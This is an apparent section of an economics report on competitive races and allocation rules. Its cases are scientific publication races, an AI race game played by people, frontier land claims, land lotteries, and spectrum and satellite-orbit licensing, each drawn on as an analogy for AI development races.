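In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with good early results. They told half of them that a rival team was almost certainly doing the same work, and the other half that this was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The first group also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but their score on a list of six checks was only 3.4 percent lower. The answers were similar when they extended the survey to other fields, with 8,237 responses in total.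 In every field, researchers with a likely rival planned to finish sooner, and in almost every field they planned fewer checks.

Taken at face value, the responses indicate that competition made these scientists much faster and only a little less careful, though some may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. In the Armstrong model of the AI race, by contrast, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety.

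### The cost of doing the work again

Later researchers uploaded better structures of the same proteins, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Suppose a team could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a rough one in six months. A second team must then spend a year producing the good one, so the two teams spend 18 months on work that one careful team could have done in 12.

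Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. With other assumptions about the cost of a structure, the range is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. They don't subtract the value of having a rough structure sooner. A rough structure may be enough for a scientist who only wants to know what a protein does, but drug designers need more detail, and about 35 percent of the structures from competing teams fall short of a proposed minimum resolution for drug design.

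A poor structure harms few people, and someone can always redo it, so these results are only a limited guide to AI. The same carelessness in AI would do far more harm, because a catastrophe might leave nobody able to repair the mistake. But an AI company also has a stronger reason to be careful, because it could lose everything if it caused a catastrophe, while a biologist loses little by publishing a rough structure.

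### The actual split and the believed split

Scientists who lose a race to publish in structural biology still receive much of the credit, although economists often model scientific races as winner-takes-all. Hill and Stein found that the second paper receives 21 percent fewer citations than the first, which gives it 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. The second paper is also about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, which explains most of the difference in citations.

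These races are close to a natural experiment because, once both teams have uploaded their structures, the order of publication depends heavily on luck, such as how quickly reviewers respond. Winning teams were slightly more likely to come from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

Scientists expect losing a race to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and a rival then published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with what happened in all the races and in the races most like the imagined one.

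| | All races | Most similar races | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing afterward | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Second team's share of citations | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The simple contest for a prize of 100 illustrates how much the mistaken belief about citations could matter. With the true 56–44 split, the prize gap is 12 and each side spends 3. With the 71–29 split that scientists expect, the gap is 42 and each side spends 10.5. People choose their effort before they know the outcome, so how hard they race depends on the split they expect, even if the true split is much more even.

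Scientists may be less mistaken than the table suggests. The archive identifies rivals only by the protein they study, but a biologist might also lose credit to a team whose work overlaps in some other way. Citations to one paper also measure only part of what scientists lose when another team wins. Over the next five years, members of the losing team received 20 percent fewer citations to their other work than members of the winning team, and the gap was 34 percent for scientists early in their careers.

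Some losers also do worse than average. When a well-known laboratory beats a lesser-known one, the loser gets 35 percent of the citations, and a team that publishes about eight months after its rival gets about a third. Both shares are still above the 29 percent that scientists expected.

None of these studies tested whether scientists slow down when their beliefs about the split are corrected. The closest evidence is the experiment with imagined rivals, in which people planned to work faster just because they believed a rival existed. Hill and Stein suggest that accurate information about the true odds and costs of losing could reduce the pressure to race, without any change in how the field gives credit. Some journals have changed the rule itself. In 2018 the editors of *PLoS Biology* announced that they would consider papers from teams that had recently lost a race, which should give those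 teams more credit and lets them expect it in advance.

A company's promise to share AI wealth can likewise slow its rivals only as far as they believe it. Even a promise the company secretly planned to break could slow them until they found out.

### A race game with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a simple race game for money. They analyzed 338 participants from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

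The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize equally. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6.

A player who won after making Unsafe moves risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a tie, both players faced this risk, but a loser faced none. The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game if both always made the same choice, and how often the participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

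| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would do far better if they always chose Safe, but each is strongly tempted to cheat. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player never chooses Unsafe. The other can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. This raises that player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

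Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected players to make fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But the group's makeup also differed. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

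The other findings are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The strongest is that players tended to match their opponent's last move. In the most detailed version of the main analysis, if a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Part of this may be because some pairs played more aggressively throughout. In another analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general tendency, the figure fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

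The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis, and only narrowly. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

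Some Unsafe choices may also have had little to do with winning, because Unsafe paid more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did. The setback hurt only a player who won or tied, so the game had no equivalent of a disaster that also harms the loser.

The winner received 100 and the loser nothing at every risk level, so the experiment can't show whether a more equal split would have made players more careful. A version in which some pairs played for a 60–40 split would test that. Another version could use the same split for every pair but tell some pairs that the loser might not be paid. This would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of believing it will be followed.

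## American frontier land and the cost of claiming too early

People in nineteenth-century America competed for farms, a larger prize than the £2 in the laboratory race game. The law often gave land to whoever claimed it first, and economists have used this history to work out the costs of first possession. Georgia and Oklahoma also gave some land away by lottery, which lets economists compare the two rules.

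### What counts as possession

Any rule of first possession has to define possession. American law students usually study this problem through *Pierson v. Post*, which New York's Supreme Court decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on an empty beach when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, but the state Supreme Court reversed the judgment.

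Judge Tompkins wrote for the majority that chasing a wild animal gives the hunter no right to it. A hunter owns an animal after wounding it mortally, as long as the pursuit continues, or after catching it in a net or trap it can't escape. Tompkins wanted certainty and peace, and he wrote that granting ownership for seeing or chasing an animal would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Witnesses may never agree on who saw a fox first, though they can usually agree on who killed it.

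Judge Livingston dissented because he was more concerned with incentives. He argued that foxes killed farmers' poultry, so the law should encourage hunting, and that few people would keep a pack of hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end of a day's chase. He would have given the fox to any pursuer with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

The two judges disagreed about how far a chase must go before the pursuer owns the animal. If ownership begins late in the chase, it is easy to see who has qualified, but everyone who nearly gets that far has wasted their effort. Granting ownership earlier protects that effort, but it also rewards people for starting a chase before they have any use for the animal.

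### The Homestead Act and land that already had people on it

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim up to 160 acres of federal land, but got full title only after living there for five years, improving the land and building a house. Buyers could get title at once for $1.25 an acre. In both cases the land went to the first person to register for it. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) puts the total transferred to private owners under the Act at 270 million acres.

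In his complaint, as the Supreme Court of New York recorded it, Post called the beach "unpossessed and waste land". The federal government treated much of the West the same way, although Native nations lived there. Haddock (1986), in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, points out that the interior was legally unowned only because the law did not recognize American Indians as its owners. In three cases in the 1820s and 1830s, the US Supreme Court held that tribes could occupy their land but that ultimate ownership belonged to the federal government, so the tribes could not sell it. Someone had to decide whose possession counted before anyone could claim land as its first possessor, and Haddock argues that this takes a government strong enough to enforce its decision.

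The government also broke promises about land it had recognized as Native. Until about 1870, according to Allen and Leonard, it signed treaties that left several Great Plains tribes with huge territories, because it was too weak to take that land. After the Civil War, its army grew stronger relative to the tribes, and railroads made the land more valuable. The tribes refused to renegotiate, and the government began taking land anyway.

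Allen and Leonard call this a time-consistency problem because keeping the treaties was in the government's interest when it signed them but not later. The treaties were a credible commitment only while the tribes could inflict heavy losses on the government for breaking them. A promise to share AGI wealth could fail the same way once one side pulled far ahead.

### Claiming thirty years too early

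Even if nobody already lived on the land, first possession could destroy most of the value of opening it. Haddock took this reasoning from a model that the economist Yoram Barzel used in 1968 to study inventions. In 1990, Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill applied similar reasoning to homesteading.

Take a plot that would earn a rent of 1 this year if someone farmed it. The rent grows by 3 percent a year as the population grows, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Claiming the plot, which includes moving there, clearing it and building a house, costs 100.

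A farmer who was certain of getting the plot could choose the best time to claim it. Each year of waiting loses that year's rent but saves 5 in interest on the 100 that claiming costs. The farmer should wait until the rent reaches 5, which happens in year 54. A rent that grows forever at 3 percent is worth the current rent divided by 0.02, the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate. The plot is therefore worth 250 in year 54, and the farmer gains 150 after paying to claim it. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that gain is worth about 10 today.

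If the plot goes to whoever claims it first, a farmer who waits until year 54 will find it taken. Claiming in year 53 is almost as profitable, so a rival will try to claim it then, and another will come in year 52 to get there first. Claimants keep moving the date earlier until the plot is worth no more than it costs to claim, which happens in year 23, when the rent is 2 and the plot is worth 100.

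| Year of claim | Rent that year | Net value today |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 0 |
| 37 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 46 | 4 | 9.9 |
| 54 | 5 | 10.3 |

The whole net value has disappeared, although nobody has fought and only one farmer has moved. For about thirty years the winner receives less in rent than the 100 would have earned in interest, and those losses cancel out all the later gains. Economists call this rent dissipation.

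A rule can recover most of the lost value without stopping the race completely. Delaying the claim from year 23 to year 37 recovers nearly four-fifths of it, and the last eight years of waiting add very little.

Haddock recommends that the government take title to such land and auction it. In the example, a bidder would pay up to about 10 today for the right to the plot and then wait until year 54, because nobody else could take it. An auction may be impossible when nobody can describe the resource in advance, as with most inventions. Haddock would then limit how long the first possessor keeps it. If the claimant's title lasted only 50 years, racing claimants would arrive in year 38 instead of year 23. That would save about 8.5 of the 10.3, provided the land still earned rent for someone after the title expired.

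Haddock also sees a limit to the auction solution. If a government can become richer by taking title to unowned resources, other governments will compete to take title first, and an auction inside one country would not change that race.

### Why unequal claimants waste less

The loss is complete only when the claimants are equal. In *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, Lueck (1995) modeled how a first-possession rule can avoid such losses, and differences between claimants are one reason it might.

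Suppose one farmer lives nearby and can claim the plot for 80, while everyone else would have to pay 100. The others will not come before year 23, so the nearby farmer can wait until just before then. The farmer pays 80 for land worth 100, and that gain of 20 is worth 6.3 today. Without rivals, the farmer would have waited until year 46 and made a gain worth 11.9 today, so the race destroys a little less than half of the value instead of all of it.

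If the nearby farmer's cost is 50, the race destroys only 3 percent. At 40 it destroys nothing, because year 23 would have been the farmer's best date anyway. The loss depends on how far the best claimant is ahead of the second best, so adding more claimants at a cost of 100 changes nothing. The Armstrong model of the AI race is similar in that a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions.

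### The Oklahoma run

A government can prevent early settlement by keeping everyone out until a fixed date. The land is still valuable on opening day, so people compete for it in other ways. If the government in the example opened the plot in year 54, the winner would gain 150, and rivals would be willing to spend up to that much on faster horses, better information or cheating.

The best-known opening of this kind took place in the Oklahoma District, nearly 3,000 square miles of land that the Creek and Seminole nations had conditionally ceded in 1866. Congress completed the transfer in March 1889, and President Benjamin Harrison announced that settlers could enter at noon on April 22. The law barred anyone who went in early to "enter upon and occupy" land from claiming any.

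Chapman (1957), in *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma*, describes how badly this clause worked. Railroad workers, deputy marshals, mail carriers and army teamsters were in the district lawfully before the opening, and some of them, later called "legal sooners", used the head start to claim land. Others entered early without permission. Two federal inspectors reported about 300 people in and around the town site of Guthrie before noon, and one inspector saw men finish a survey of the town before 11 a.m. The first person to file a sworn statement at the Guthrie land office denying early entry was a sooner.

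*Order and Disorder* (1993), a history of the Oklahoma land runs, cites some accounts from the time alleging that as many as half of the successful claimants in 1889 were sooners. Disappointed settlers had reason to exaggerate, but *What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush?*, an article on History.com, reports about 5,000 contested claims by 1892. Lawyers argued all the way to the US Supreme Court about whether a person could be in the district without having "entered upon and occupied" it. Tompkins had hoped that a clear test of capture would prevent such disputes. Oklahoma had a fairly clear rule for claiming a plot, but the rule about who could compete was vague, and the government could not enforce it across the whole district.

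### How much the rush wasted

*Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) studied more than 73,000 homestead claims from five Oklahoma runs and one lottery. Settlers moved faster when the land was better or racing took less money or effort. This is what the theory predicts if people keep putting money and effort into speed until little of the gain is left. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) likewise concluded that participants lost some, and perhaps all, of the benefit of the free land.

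Total loss seems unlikely, because the runs were smaller than in popular accounts. Federal land records point to a much smaller rush for farms than the History.com article describes. The article says that settlers claimed more than 11,000 farms on the first day, which would be nearly every 160-acre plot in the district. Newspaper reports of huge crowds mostly came from town sites such as Guthrie, where people wanted building lots. After the Cheyenne and Arapaho run of 1892, between 2 million and 2.8 million of the 3.5 million acres on offer were still unclaimed. Settlers had no need to race for land that would stay unclaimed, so most of the waste must have been on the better land.

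Early settlement may also have done harm that lasted much longer than the race. Allen and Leonard (2021) used satellite data to compare homesteaded land with land that the government sold for cash in the same period. They found that homesteading had a negative effect on modern land use, and that neither land quality nor the kind of title could explain it. They hypothesize that the first homesteaders settled "in the way" of later development. If so, the damage was greater than the simple example suggests, because in that example a plot claimed too early ends up as useful as one claimed on time.

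### A rush that suited the government

Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, argued that the government kept homesteading despite the wasteful race for land because it was a cheap way to hold territory that others also claimed. The Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all threatened American control of the West at some point. Free land drew thousands of settlers into a chosen area, where they organized and defended it. If the government had auctioned the land and let buyers wait to settle it, it would have needed soldiers to guard empty country.

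In the example, waiting until year 54 is worth about 10 more than letting people race, but someone has to keep others off the plot for another thirty years. If guarding it costs more than about 2 a year, and settlers would make guards unnecessary, the government does better by letting people race. It then doesn't have to pay for an army, though the settlers bear the cost of arriving too early.

The timing of most homesteads fits this explanation poorly. By 1890 the Confederacy was gone and the government faced no serious military threat in the West, yet 63 percent of the 1.27 million homesteads in Allen and Leonard's 2024 data came after 1895. They argue that the government by then faced a legal threat instead. Tribes could sue for land that the government had taken in breach of treaties, and a judge might have returned the land if it was empty. Once thousands of farmers lived on it, a tribe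 that won its case could expect only money.

To test this, Allen and Leonard matched homestead and cash-sale records from 16 western states with records of treaties and land cessions. Late homesteads were mostly on land the government had taken, especially where its legal position was weakest. Price could explain part of this pattern. Nobody would pay $1.25 an acre for land worth less, so homesteaders would have dominated poor land even if the government had no plan. Allen and Leonard include low prices in their theory, because doubtful title made land less valuable, but this makes it hard to separate the government's intentions from the effect of the $1.25 price.

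In *Why the Rush?* (2026), Allen and Leonard extend the argument to the whole period and say that homesteading established American sovereignty without military force. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier article, where they write that military conflict had helped to decimate the tribes by 1890. The word "cheap" also covers only the government's costs and leaves out the ruinous losses of the tribes that homesteading displaced.

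Governments sometimes want a race because the people who hurry to claim land also secure it against a rival. This matters for any plan to replace a race with an agreed division. A government that sees AGI or, later, resources beyond Earth this way will not give up first possession just because economists show it is wasteful. It would also need some assurance that the rival will not take what it leaves unclaimed.

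### The Oklahoma lottery of 1901

When the government opened the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache, Wichita and Caddo lands in 1901, Interior Secretary Ethan Allen Hitchcock wanted to avoid what he called "the old method of wild scramble", HistoryNet reports. The government held a lottery instead. People registered in July, and officials drew names to set the order in which they could choose plots.

The rush began before the government announced the lottery. The Encyclopedia of Oklahoma History and Culture's *Kiowa Comanche Apache Opening* cites an estimate of up to 50,000 trespassers on the reservation in the preceding months, too many for the cavalry to control. Many were looking for precious metals in the Wichita Mountains, so not all of them were waiting for farms. But until President McKinley proclaimed the lottery on July 4, about a month before the opening, people who expected the usual advantage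 from being early had no reason to stay out.

A fast horse gave no advantage in the lottery, but entering still cost money. More than 165,000 people registered for 13,000 homesteads, a chance of about 1 in 13. If each homestead was worth $500 more than it cost to settle, a registration was worth about $39. If the trip to register cost that much in fares and lost wages, the registrants as a group gained nothing. Cheap entry keeps this waste per person small but also attracts more people, which later became a problem in lotteries for radio licenses. Bohanon and Coelho found that the Oklahoma runs and the lottery imposed different real costs, although participants competed away some of the gains under both.

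### Georgia's lotteries and the parcels that stayed the wrong size

Georgia had used lotteries much earlier and on a larger scale. In the first third of the nineteenth century, it gave away almost three-quarters of its land in eight lotteries, after forcing out the Creek and Cherokee. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, trace the choice to two scandals of the 1790s, including one in which land companies bribed most of the state legislature. Officials put names in one barrel and parcels in another, with enough blank slips to make the numbers equal. Leaving out a rival's name would hardly have improved anyone's odds, and bribing a surveyor to mark out a better parcel was pointless because the briber would probably not win it.

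Lottery winners did not have to live on their land and could sell it immediately. Every parcel had an owner from the start, so nobody could gain land by settling early, and owners could leave their land empty until farming became profitable. Many winners never moved. Eighteen years after the 1832 Cherokee lottery, winners were only two percentage points more likely than losers to live in the area.

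According to the Coase theorem in economics, who gets a resource first should not affect efficiency if trading is easy, because the people who can use it best will buy it. Georgia's land lotteries test this over an unusually long period. Surveyors, who often knew little about the land, had divided each area into equal parcels, from 40 acres in some areas to 490 in others. They drew 40-acre parcels in part of the Cherokee country because people believed it was full of gold. The gold rush there mostly failed, leaving the owners with very small farms.

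People bought and sold whole parcels easily, but parcel sizes hardly changed. Bleakley and Ferrie compared farms in the lottery area with farms in nearby counties where settlers had obtained land in other ways. For 50 to 80 years, the original parcel size predicted the average farm size almost one for one, and the effect took 150 years to disappear. They estimate that badly sized parcels reduced land values by about 20 percent in 1880. The estimate depends on the neighboring counties having similar land, but comparisons across boundaries within the lottery area gave similar results.

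Trade was slow to correct the sizes because a farmer who wanted more land needed the land next door. Suppose two neighboring farms are each 20 acres too small, and the loss from being the wrong size grows with the square of the shortfall. If each farm loses 1, they lose 2 in total. Moving 20 acres from one farm to the other makes one the right size but leaves the other 40 acres short, with a loss of 4, so the neighbors would do better to leave the boundary alone. One could buy the other's whole farm, but where a good farm needed several parcels, any one owner could hold out for a higher price. Some owners had also moved west, and nobody could find them.

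Dividing the land equally would have been even worse. The 1832 lottery had nine applicants for each 160-acre parcel, so equal shares would have been about 18 acres, too small to farm. These difficulties come from dividing land that is useful only in large connected pieces. A division of a company's profits is much easier to correct later, because owners can sell any part of their share without a neighbor's consent.

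## Radio frequencies and satellite orbits under five allocation rules

Georgia and Oklahoma each tried more than one way of giving away land, but radio frequencies and satellite orbits have been allocated under five rules. In the United States, companies have obtained frequencies by being first on the air, by winning a hearing, by lottery and by auction. Satellite operators obtain frequencies and orbits by filing first with an international agency. Like a plot of land, a frequency is of little use to two parties at once, because nearby transmitters that share it interfere with each other.

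### First on the air

American broadcasting began in 1920 under a 1912 law that Congress had written mainly for ships. The law required a license from the Secretary of Commerce. An appeals court ruled in 1923 that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse one, though he could still choose the frequency. The Commerce Department protected stations that were already using a channel and made newcomers use another channel or share the hours. Owners bought and sold stations together with their frequencies.

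The system broke down in 1926. The department had given WJAZ, a Chicago station owned by the Zenith company, only two hours a week, and Zenith moved the station without permission to a frequency reserved for Canada. The government prosecuted, but in April a federal court ruled that the 1912 law gave Hoover no power to restrict a station's frequency or hours. The Justice Department agreed in July, and Hoover stopped trying to restrict them. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months, joining more than 500 others, and many existing stations changed frequency or raised their power.

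In the usual account, radio interference in the 1920s proved that private claims to frequencies cannot work. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The Radio Act of 1927 had already ruled out private ownership of frequencies and set up a commission to license stations.

The economist Thomas Hazlett rejected this account in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), arguing that priority of use had worked well enough until the government stopped enforcing it, and that the courts were about to restore it. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ruled for WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, against a newcomer that had moved close to its frequency. The judge held that WGN had acquired a right through earlier use, and ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles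 away. Three weeks later Congress required license applicants to give up any claim to own a frequency. Hazlett argued that Congress chose licensing because it gave large broadcasters the protection they wanted from new competitors and gave politicians the influence they wanted over who broadcast.

Hazlett's case rests heavily on a single county court ruling. At night, listeners could pick up a powerful station from several states away, so a station might have had to sue dozens of others in many courts. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, offer a less cynical reason for the law, arguing that members of Congress understood the case for private rights but rejected it because they feared that a few companies would control public debate.

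Both sides agree that the rush came after the government stopped protecting earlier users. This supports Hazlett on one point, since it makes the rush poor evidence against an enforced rule of first possession. But such a rule also rewards haste, and the new law did not end that reward. In 1928 the new commission announced that if two stations were otherwise equal, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better claim. Anyone who expected this in 1926 had good reason to start broadcasting before Congress acted.

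### Hearings

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing in 1934. A 1945 Supreme Court decision required it to consider rival applicants for the same channel together, in a comparative hearing. Being first no longer helped, so applicants competed to look deserving.

The FCC favored applicants for broadcast licenses whose owners would run the station in person, so applicants became good at recruiting suitable people to put forward as owners. A federal appeals court struck down this preference in *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993) because the FCC had no evidence that it produced better stations, and a winner could sell the station after a year.

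Other applicants went to the commissioners directly. Richard Mack resigned from the FCC in 1958 after a congressional inquiry found that he had taken money from a lawyer connected with National Airlines, whose subsidiary had won a Miami television channel. The FCC later took the channel away. Because the license was free and worth millions, an applicant could rationally spend a great deal on lawyers and lobbyists to win it, as in the Tullock contest.

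Hearings were also slow. The FCC used them to award the first cellular telephone licenses in the thirty largest markets, and it told Congress in a 1997 report that the average wait for those licenses was 720 days.

A government that promised the gains from AGI to the most responsible company would be holding a hearing of this kind. Companies would put some of their effort into real precautions, which is better than a pure race for speed, but they would put the rest into whatever was easy to produce and visible to the judges.

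### Lotteries for cellular licenses

Congress allowed the FCC to use lotteries in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the agency adopted them for the remaining cellular markets. The average wait fell to 412 days. Because winners were chosen at random, applicants no longer had to persuade anyone. A lottery removes the reward for speed in Gan's model of AI labs for the same reason. But a lottery still rewards entering, and applying for a cellular license was cheap compared with what the license could be worth.

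The thirty largest markets had attracted about 200 applications under the hearing rule. One later group of thirty smaller markets attracted more than 5,000, and the FCC eventually received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular lotteries. Businesses known as application mills sold standard filings to members of the public, most of whom did not intend to run a telephone company. Some applicants agreed to share the license if any of them won.

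The best-known winners, a group of dentists, won the Cape Cod license in 1989 and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. If an application cost $1,000, entering a lottery for that license would have been worthwhile, on average, until 41,000 people had applied. At that assumed price, 400,000 applications would have cost $400 million, and nearly all of them won nothing.

Resale eventually put the licenses in the hands of companies that could use them, but it took time. A company that wanted to cover a whole region had to buy out one winner after another, and any of them could hold out for a higher price, as the owners of Georgia's 40-acre parcels could. The public, which had given the licenses away, got none of the resale price.

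### Auctions, from Coase to the first receipts

Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, had proposed in 1951 that the government instead sell frequencies to the highest bidder. Ronald Coase, whose theorem about trade the Georgia lotteries later helped to test, made the full argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He pointed out that land and labor are scarce too, and that people divide them through prices without a commission. He thought the confusion of 1926 arose because nobody had defined who owned which frequencies. When he presented the idea to the FCC in 1959, one commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke.

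Congress approved auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, raised $617 million from ten nationwide licenses for advanced paging services. By March 1995, bidders had promised about $7 billion for 99 mobile phone licenses. The average wait for a license was 233 days.

Suppose a license is worth 100 to either of two equal rivals. In a hearing that works like the simple contest, each spends 25 on lawyers and lobbying. That 50 is lost to rent dissipation whoever wins, and the rivals keep 25 each on average. In an auction, they bid against each other until the price is close to 100. The winner's payment isn't lost, because the government can spend it or return it to taxpayers. But the rivals end up with almost nothing, which helps explain why broadcasters and telephone companies did not demand auctions sooner.

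An auction's weakness is that it measures willingness to pay, which depends on how much money a bidder already has. Suppose a newcomer who would earn 100 from the license but can borrow only 40 bids against an established company that would earn 60. The established company wins for a little over 40.

The FCC tried to correct for this in 1996 by reserving some licenses for smaller firms and letting them pay over ten years. The easy credit let firms with little money bid high, and bids reached $10.2 billion. The largest winner, NextWave, could not raise the $4.7 billion it had promised and went bankrupt in 1998. The FCC tried to take the licenses back, but NextWave won in the Supreme Court in 2003. Much of the spectrum went unused in the meantime.

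People who expect an auction also have a reason to be rich by the time it opens, like the households in Maresca's model. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) mentions that governments could one day auction permits to capture sunlight or titles to stars. The company that had won the AI race could probably outbid everyone. Such an auction would prevent a rush for the stars but leave much of the reason to rush for AGI in place. Paying out the proceeds equally would reduce that reason, because those who lost the race would receive part of the price.

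### First filing for orbits

An auction also needs a seller, and no government owns the space above every country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, uses a queue to keep satellites from interfering with one another.

A company must file through its government, which sends the ITU a description of the planned satellites, their orbits and their frequencies, and later a more detailed request for coordination. The date the ITU receives that request generally determines the system's place in the queue. Later filers must negotiate with earlier ones whose signals their systems might disturb. A filing lapses if the operator does not begin using the frequencies within seven years.

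A filing is far cheaper than a satellite, so governments have filed for many satellites that nobody had the money, or perhaps the intention, to build. Engineers call these paper satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator moves with the Earth's rotation and appears fixed in the sky, which makes a position there valuable for television and telephone links. In the most famous case of paper satellites, an American entrepreneur persuaded the Tongan government in the late 1980s to file for 16 of the last good positions over the Pacific, though Tonga had no satellites. Intelsat, the international consortium that then carried most satellite traffic, accused Tonga of speculating, and Tonga settled for six positions. Its agent company then offered positions for rent at about $2 million a year.

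One can defend Tonga's claims, because rich countries had taken the best positions simply by having rockets first, and a queue that anyone could join was one of the few ways for a poor country to get a share. But when claims are free, it is worth making one even with no plan to use the position.

The ITU began asking for evidence of manufacturing and launch contracts in the late 1990s, and added filing fees. These steps did little to limit filings for large satellite networks in low orbit, because an operator could secure the rights for a whole network by launching a single satellite. *One Million (Paper) Satellites* (Falle et al., 2023) counted more than a million satellites in filings made between 2017 and 2022.

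### What a deadline does

In 2019 an ITU conference closed the gap for the frequency bands that most large networks use. An operator must still have its first satellite working within seven years of filing. It must then launch 10 percent of the network within the next two years, half within five and all of it within seven, or 14 years after filing. An operator that misses a deadline keeps a claim only in proportion to what it has launched.

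This use-it-or-lose-it rule removes claims that exist only on paper, but it also brings back the homestead problem of developing a resource too early. In the frontier plot example, an owner with secure title does best by leaving the land empty until year 54. To an outsider, that owner looks the same as a speculator with a paper satellite. Any deadline before year 54 reduces the plot's value, and a deadline in year 23 would destroy as much value as the race did.

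A long deadline therefore does little harm but removes few empty claims, while a short one removes more of them but makes people launch before it is worthwhile. Deadlines also change who can hold a claim. Under pure first filing, Tonga could compete with the United States, but with a deadline, a claim is worth most to whoever has rockets.

### Amazon's missed deadline

National regulators can set stricter deadlines for their own companies. In the United States, the FCC has long grouped applications for competing satellite networks into processing rounds. Companies that apply in the same window have equal priority, and networks from later rounds must protect those from earlier rounds from interference. Filing a week sooner within a window brings no advantage, so rounds reduce the pressure to file early. In return, a company had to launch half of its network within six years and the rest within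 nine.

The FCC approved Amazon's broadband network, now called Amazon Leo, in July 2020. Half of its 3,232 satellites had to be working by July 30, 2026. Amazon had launched 180 when it asked for more time in January, and Payload's *FCC Gives Amazon Leo More Time to Launch* put the number at 331 around the time the FCC granted the extension. Amazon blamed a shortage of rockets and other delays.

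Under the usual rule, Amazon would have kept only the satellites in orbit on the deadline, which it expected to be about 700. In June, the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) gave Amazon a partial reprieve, letting it continue launching but keeping the final deadline of July 2029. If Amazon missed the July 2026 deadline, it would forfeit its bond, a sum that operators pledge against failure. Satellites it launched after that date would also lose their priority over networks from later rounds for up to 20 months, or until half the network was working. Amazon could cut that period to 15 months by proving that it had built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and booked the rockets to launch them.

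SpaceX, which runs the much larger Starlink network, had argued against this, saying that other operators plan on the FCC enforcing its deadlines. It wanted the satellites that Amazon had not launched to go into a new round. The FCC replied that Amazon's actions had shown it meant to build the network, so rivals should have planned for all of it. It also noted that SpaceX was the only company selling broadband from low orbit to American consumers. Strict enforcement would have taken away most of Amazon's claim and left SpaceX alone in that market.

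The FCC had good reasons, but the case shows why a threat to cancel an operator's rights for missing a deadline is hard to believe. By the deadline, a serious operator has spent heavily (Amazon had spent more than $10 billion), and canceling its rights would hurt the customers the rule is meant to serve. An operator that expects leniency has less reason to launch quickly or to claim only what it can launch.

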